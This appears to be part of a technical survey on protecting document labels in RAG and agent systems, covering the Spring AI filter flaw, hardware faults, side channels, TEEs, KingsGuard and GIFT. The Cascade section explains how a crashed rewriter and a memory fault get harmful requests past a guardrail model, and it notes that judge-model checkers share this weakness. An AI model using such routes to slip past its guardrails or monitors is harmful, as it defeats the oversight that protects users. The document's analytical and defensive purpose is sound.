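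### Altering a label or the check

*CVE-2026-22729* (2026), a security notice from Spring, which makes popular Java programming tools, describes a flaw in how Spring AI filters vector searches by metadata. Spring AI inserted users' text into the filter without ensuring that the database would treat it only as data. A logged-in user could therefore change the filter's meaning and retrieve documents that it should have excluded. Spring rated the flaw's severity "high" and released fixed versions in March 2026.

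During such an attack, every label in the database could be correct and the filter could run before the search, as early enforcement requires, but the system would apply the wrong filter.

Attackers can also target the labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that random errors in 5% to 10% of labels leave some graph-search defences vulnerable. An attacker who could choose which label to corrupt would need to change only the one on the salary review.

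A label is also an unusually good target for a hardware fault. Banerjee and colleagues note that large models often tolerate a few changed bits, since each of their billions of weights matters little. But a trust label can be a single bit, and changing it makes the system treat an outsider's email as a trusted document.

### Inferring secrets from side effects

A side channel reveals information through a side effect of computing, such as how long an operation takes, which parts of a shared cache it uses, or how much data it sends. The attacker never reads the secret itself, so a rule about who may read it doesn't apply.

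Espiritu and Cash's attack on PostgreSQL, which recovered hidden values from response times, is the best evidence that this can expose stored records. For hardware, Banerjee and colleagues cite NVLeak, a 2023 timing attack on memory that keeps its contents without power. They write that it leaks secret knowledge from vector databases but list it in their table as exposing a model's architecture, so it is weak evidence of a danger to the salary review.

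Most of the hardware research concerns other secrets. The survey's table lists seven kinds of timing attack, six of which expose only a model's architecture or weights. The seventh, cache attacks, is also listed as exposing training data and users' questions. This may mean documents are harder to recover through timing, or just that researchers have been more interested in stealing models.

### Cascade and combined attacks

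*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 papers on algorithmic attacks, 100 catalogued software flaws, and hardware attacks from the research literature. It also presents a design for a testing tool that combines these attacks and flaws. Given an attacker's goal and level of access, a language model looks for a sequence of weaknesses that would achieve the goal.

They argue that a defence at one layer often rests on an assumption that an attack at another layer can break. For example, a company may rely on an administrator's approval of each document to keep false ones out of its database. A software flaw that lets an outsider write to the database directly would bypass that approval.

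The abstract describes two demonstrations. In the first, a harmful request gets past two protections in a pipeline. One is a component that rewrites users' questions, and the other is a guardrail, a separate model that blocks unsafe requests. A software flaw crashes the rewriting component, and the pipeline continues without it. A memory fault then changes the guardrail's copy of the request so that it looks harmless, while the main model receives the original.

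The researchers tested parts of this sequence. With 50 harmful requests, three kinds of simulated memory fault got 72%, 82% and 94% of them past the guardrail. Separately, they found wording that made the main model comply with 82% of the requests. They took the probability of causing the fault in real memory from other papers and multiplied the three figures. For the best variant, this gives

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75.

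The 75% figure was calculated, not measured by running the complete attack. It assumes the steps are independent and leaves out the chance of crashing the rewriting component and of getting the attacker's program onto the same physical machine as the guardrail. The wording also came from a method that needs access to a model's weights, although such wording sometimes works on other models.

This demonstration leaked no confidential data, but it matters for IFC because a separate checker, such as FlowSeal's judge model, has the same weakness. The checker approves a message based on its own copy, so a fault that changes only that copy lets the real message through.

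The second demonstration would be more relevant, because it tampers with a knowledge database so that an agent sends a user's data to a malicious application. But the body of the paper doesn't describe this attack or give results. The nearest example, described only briefly, is a malicious software package that was hidden in a published model and sent users' questions to an outside server. The researchers say they demonstrated it but give no measurements. A check on the agent's tool calls would miss this leak, because the package opens its own network connection. A monitor that covers all network traffic, like the one in Flowsh, could block it if the model ran inside the monitored area.

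*Cascade* therefore supports the claim that label checks need protection against attacks on the layers beneath them, but it doesn't show how often anyone could carry out such an attack on a real company.

### Memory-safe code and signed labels

Many software flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the area it should be using. Banerjee and colleagues recommend moving AI software from C and C++ to languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors. They also recommend hardware protections such as CHERI, in which the processor lets a program use a piece of memory only if it holds a valid token. These tokens are capabilities like the ones Hardy favoured.

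These measures make it harder to reach data without a check or to overwrite a label. Their main drawback is the work of rewriting or adapting millions of lines of code, for which the survey gives no overall figure. They wouldn't have prevented the Spring AI flaw, because it was a mistake in the program's logic and Java already rules out most memory errors.

Labels can have their own protection. When the indexer stores a chunk, it can use a secret key to compute a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key:

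code = MAC(key; chunk ID, text, reader list, version).

If someone adds Ben to the salary review's reader list, the code no longer matches and the retrieval software can reject the chunk. The version number keeps an attacker from restoring an old record, with its valid code, from when Ben had access, but only if the software gets the current version from somewhere the attacker can't change.

Computing a code for each chunk takes very little computation. Protecting all of a computer's memory this way takes more, and according to the survey, it slows memory access and uses bandwidth. A code also can't detect a reader list that was wrong when the indexer signed it, or an altered filter like the one in Spring AI. A second check of each returned chunk against its reader list would have caught the altered filter, provided the check didn't use the same flawed software.

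### Isolated and attested execution

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing protects data during that work by keeping it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators can't read it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes how the hardware can also provide remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running in a genuine TEE. A company can check this evidence before it sends the salary review to a rented server.

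This mainly prevents people who control the server from reaching the data. Attestation also reveals whether someone has replaced the label-checking program before it starts. But it only identifies the program, so an attested program can still have a security flaw, and it will still show the review to Ben if its reader list is outdated. The survey adds that, besides an isolated model, agents need protections such as isolated tool calls, confidential memory and proof of where messages between agents came from.

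*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) combines a TEE with checks on an agent's behaviour to let regulators examine an AI system without seeing its weights. For each request, the software writes a list of expected tool calls, permitted operations and relevant laws. A monitor compares the agent's actions with this list and blocks any that don't match. The hardware then provides evidence of the list, the actions and the monitor's decisions.

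Attestation added less than 1% to the running time on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU. That figure excludes the checks' other overhead, such as running the language model that judges whether an action complies with the law. The evidence can prove that this model approved an action, but not that the approval was right. KNOX has no document labels and doesn't cover attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

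Duddu and colleagues' review of earlier work partly supports the 2024 claim. They credit IFC systems with controlling what agents do, but found that none of these systems protected the model's weights from the people checking the system or produced evidence that outsiders could verify. Systems that ran agents inside TEEs did both but didn't check the agents' behaviour.

Hardware isolation also has gaps. *Cascade* states that existing TEEs lack data integrity protection and so can't stop the tampering it describes, while Duddu and colleagues say TEEs protect integrity against a compromised host. These claims seem to concern different threats. Preventing other software from writing to protected memory doesn't guarantee that the hardware will detect a bit changed by a physical fault.

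### Tags in the processor

A TEE also doesn't help if the program inside it leaks the data. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband et al., 2026) addresses this by adding a form of IFC to the processor. The hardware tags sensitive data and copies the tag to anything computed from it. Tagged data can't leave the protected area without authorisation. The processor also stops the program from encoding a secret in its choice of outside memory address, or leaving it in a shared register, a small storage slot that other programs can read.

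Some results have to leave, so KingsGuard needs declassification. Developers identify in advance the routes through the program that may release data. As the program runs, the processor updates a running fingerprint at each jump from one part of the code to another:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, address jumped from, address jumped to).

If the final fingerprint matches an approved route, the data can leave. Otherwise the processor replaces it with zeros, so an attacker who makes the program jump somewhere unexpected gets nothing useful.

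Allaqband and colleagues list 12 known leaks from protected areas and report that the design prevents all of them. Their prototype ran 5.69% slower on average and needed 10.8% more hardware area. It uses RISC-V, an open processor design, so a company can't simply enable it on its existing servers.

KingsGuard would be much less useful against a prompt injection. If a hidden instruction makes the model put a salary in its reply, the program may take the same route as for a harmless reply, and the fingerprint would match. The tags also mark data only as sensitive. They can't express that Ana may read the salary review but Ben may not, so KingsGuard would have to work underneath an application's labels.

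### Labels in GPU memory

GIFT, which Shi and colleagues built after their attack on vLLM, comes closest to cross-layer IFC for language models. It labels data with the user who owns it and tracks these labels through the GPU.

Users' devices encrypt their prompts with personal keys. The serving software schedules requests and moves data without being able to read it. A small trusted program called the monitor decrypts the data as it enters the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Before a GPU program runs, the monitor checks that the program won't combine two users' data. When an answer leaves the GPU, the monitor encrypts it with the owner's key.

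If compromised serving software labels Chloe's prompt as Ben's, the monitor tries to decrypt it with Ben's key and fails, so the false label causes an error instead of a leak.

Earlier GPU tracking followed individual instructions and made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues avoided this by working out in advance how each type of GPU program moves data. In one simple example with *B* requests, each represented by *H* numbers, this reduces the tracking from 7*BH* operations to 2*B* + 1. For 32 requests of 4,096 numbers each, that is 65 operations instead of 917,504. The monitor can do the tracking on the CPU while the GPU does other work.

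GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 5%. A second version, GIFT-CC, runs in a TEE and doesn't require trust in the operating system or the cloud provider. It reduced capacity by up to 7%, or 10.7% with a common technique for generating text faster. Much of that reduction came from the TEE itself. Compared with unmodified serving software in the same kind of TEE, GIFT-CC reduced capacity by up to 4%, or 2.1% with that technique.

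The monitor has 5,600 lines of Rust. GIFT-CC's security still depends on about a million lines of Linux, 1.4 million lines of NVIDIA's driver and another NVIDIA component of unknown size. But it no longer depends on vLLM and its libraries (3.6 million lines) or on the cloud provider's software, which the paper estimates at more than 30 million lines.

Shi and colleagues didn't test GIFT with retrieval, and its design would make this difficult. A retrieval system has to read the user's question to find relevant chunks and add them to the prompt, but software outside GIFT's monitor can't read prompts. A company would have to move the search onto the user's device or into the protected area.

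Second, each region of memory has one owner. If the assistant put chunks from the project plan and the salary review into Chloe's prompt, GIFT would treat the whole prompt as hers. That would keep the text out of Ben's session, but GIFT would have no record that some of it came from the salary review. If the agent then tried to email the answer to Ben, only the application's own labels could stop it.

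The full join might connect the two, because an application could pass the context's single label to the monitor in place of a user's name. The monitor would then keep data labelled {Chloe} apart from data labelled {Ben, Chloe}. The keys would need new rules, because several people would have to be able to decrypt the same answer. Nobody has tested this suggestion.

### Verification

Formal verification can prove that the software that enforces labels is free of certain mistakes, while testing can find mistakes but not prove their absence. The 2024 survey calls for verifying the full system but concludes that verifying today's large, fast-changing AI software is infeasible. A program the size of GIFT's monitor is a more realistic target.

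Shi and colleagues used a limited form of verification. They described by hand how data moves through each type of GPU program, then used software to check that the program had no other flows. They first had to convert the code into another language, partly by hand, and an error in the conversion could affect the result. Their rules so far cover 29 types of program, enough for common models, and each new type needs a new rule.

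Verification needn't slow a running system, but it takes a lot of expert work. A proof also covers only what its model includes. If the model doesn't represent time, the proof can't rule out a timing leak.

### What each countermeasure covers

No working RAG system combines any of these countermeasures with document labels. SAG, the encrypted retrieval system described earlier, uses protected hardware, but it divides documents into private collections instead of giving them overlapping reader lists.

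| Countermeasure | Reaching data | Altering labels or checks | Side channels | Reported cost | What it lacks for document labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe code | Stops many routes | Stops many routes | No | Rewriting code | Any record of who may read what |
| Signed labels | No | Detects changed labels | No | Small for each chunk | A test in a RAG system |
| KNOX | Protects against the server's owner | Detects a replaced program | Not physical ones | Under 1% for attestation | Reader lists |
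| KingsGuard | Stops leaks from a protected area | Not its purpose | Shared storage, but not timing | 5.69% slower, 10.8% more hardware area | Tags for different readers |
| GIFT and GIFT-CC | Stop leaks between users | Make false labels useless | No | 5% to 10.7% less capacity | Retrieval and shared documents |
| Verification | Can prove some routes absent | Can prove some checks correct | Only if the proof includes them | Expert work | A proof for a whole RAG system |

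Side channels have the weakest protection. Processors can offer instructions that always take the same time, divide caches between users, or smooth out network traffic, but each of these deals with only one kind of leak. According to the survey, oblivious RAM, which hides a program's entire pattern of memory use, is too slow to be practical. Allaqband and colleagues showed that KingsGuard can work alongside a protected cache, so the separate defences can at least be combined.

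### Has the gap closed?

The word "overlook" in the 2024 claim was too strong, because IFC researchers state these exclusions openly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists its trusted components and states that its guarantees depend on them. The definition of explicit secrecy excludes timing. No security proof can cover every layer, so a paper about labels in an agent can reasonably assume a working processor.

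However, excluding an attack is safe only if another defence covers it. GIFT, KingsGuard and explicit secrecy all leave timing attacks to other defences, so a company could install all three kinds of protection and Ben could still learn about hidden documents from response times.

The gap has narrowed since 2024 because researchers have built label tracking at several lower layers. Flowsh tracks labels through files and network connections, GIFT through GPU memory, and KingsGuard through a processor. The measured overheads of GIFT and KingsGuard are low enough for ordinary use.

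The remaining problem is mostly how to connect the layers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a semantic gap between layers, in which an operating system can control which program opens a file but can't interpret what the program's actions mean. Chloe's paragraph about the new engineer has the label {Chloe} in the application, belongs to "Chloe" in GIFT, and is only "sensitive" in KingsGuard. If Ana then lets Chloe tell Ben the answer, every layer has to be updated to reflect that decision. GIFT would need to encrypt the answer for Ben, and KingsGuard would need an approved route for releasing it. If one layer isn't updated, either Ben receives nothing or someone adds an exception that lets too much through.

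For most companies, ordinary software flaws deserve attention before exotic hardware attacks. An attacker needed only a login and influence over a search filter to exploit the Spring AI flaw, whereas the attack in *Cascade* requires running a program on the right physical machine and several further steps. Installing security updates quickly and checking retrieved chunks a second time would protect the salary review better than a new processor would. Confidential computing becomes more worthwhile when the company runs its assistant on someone else's servers.
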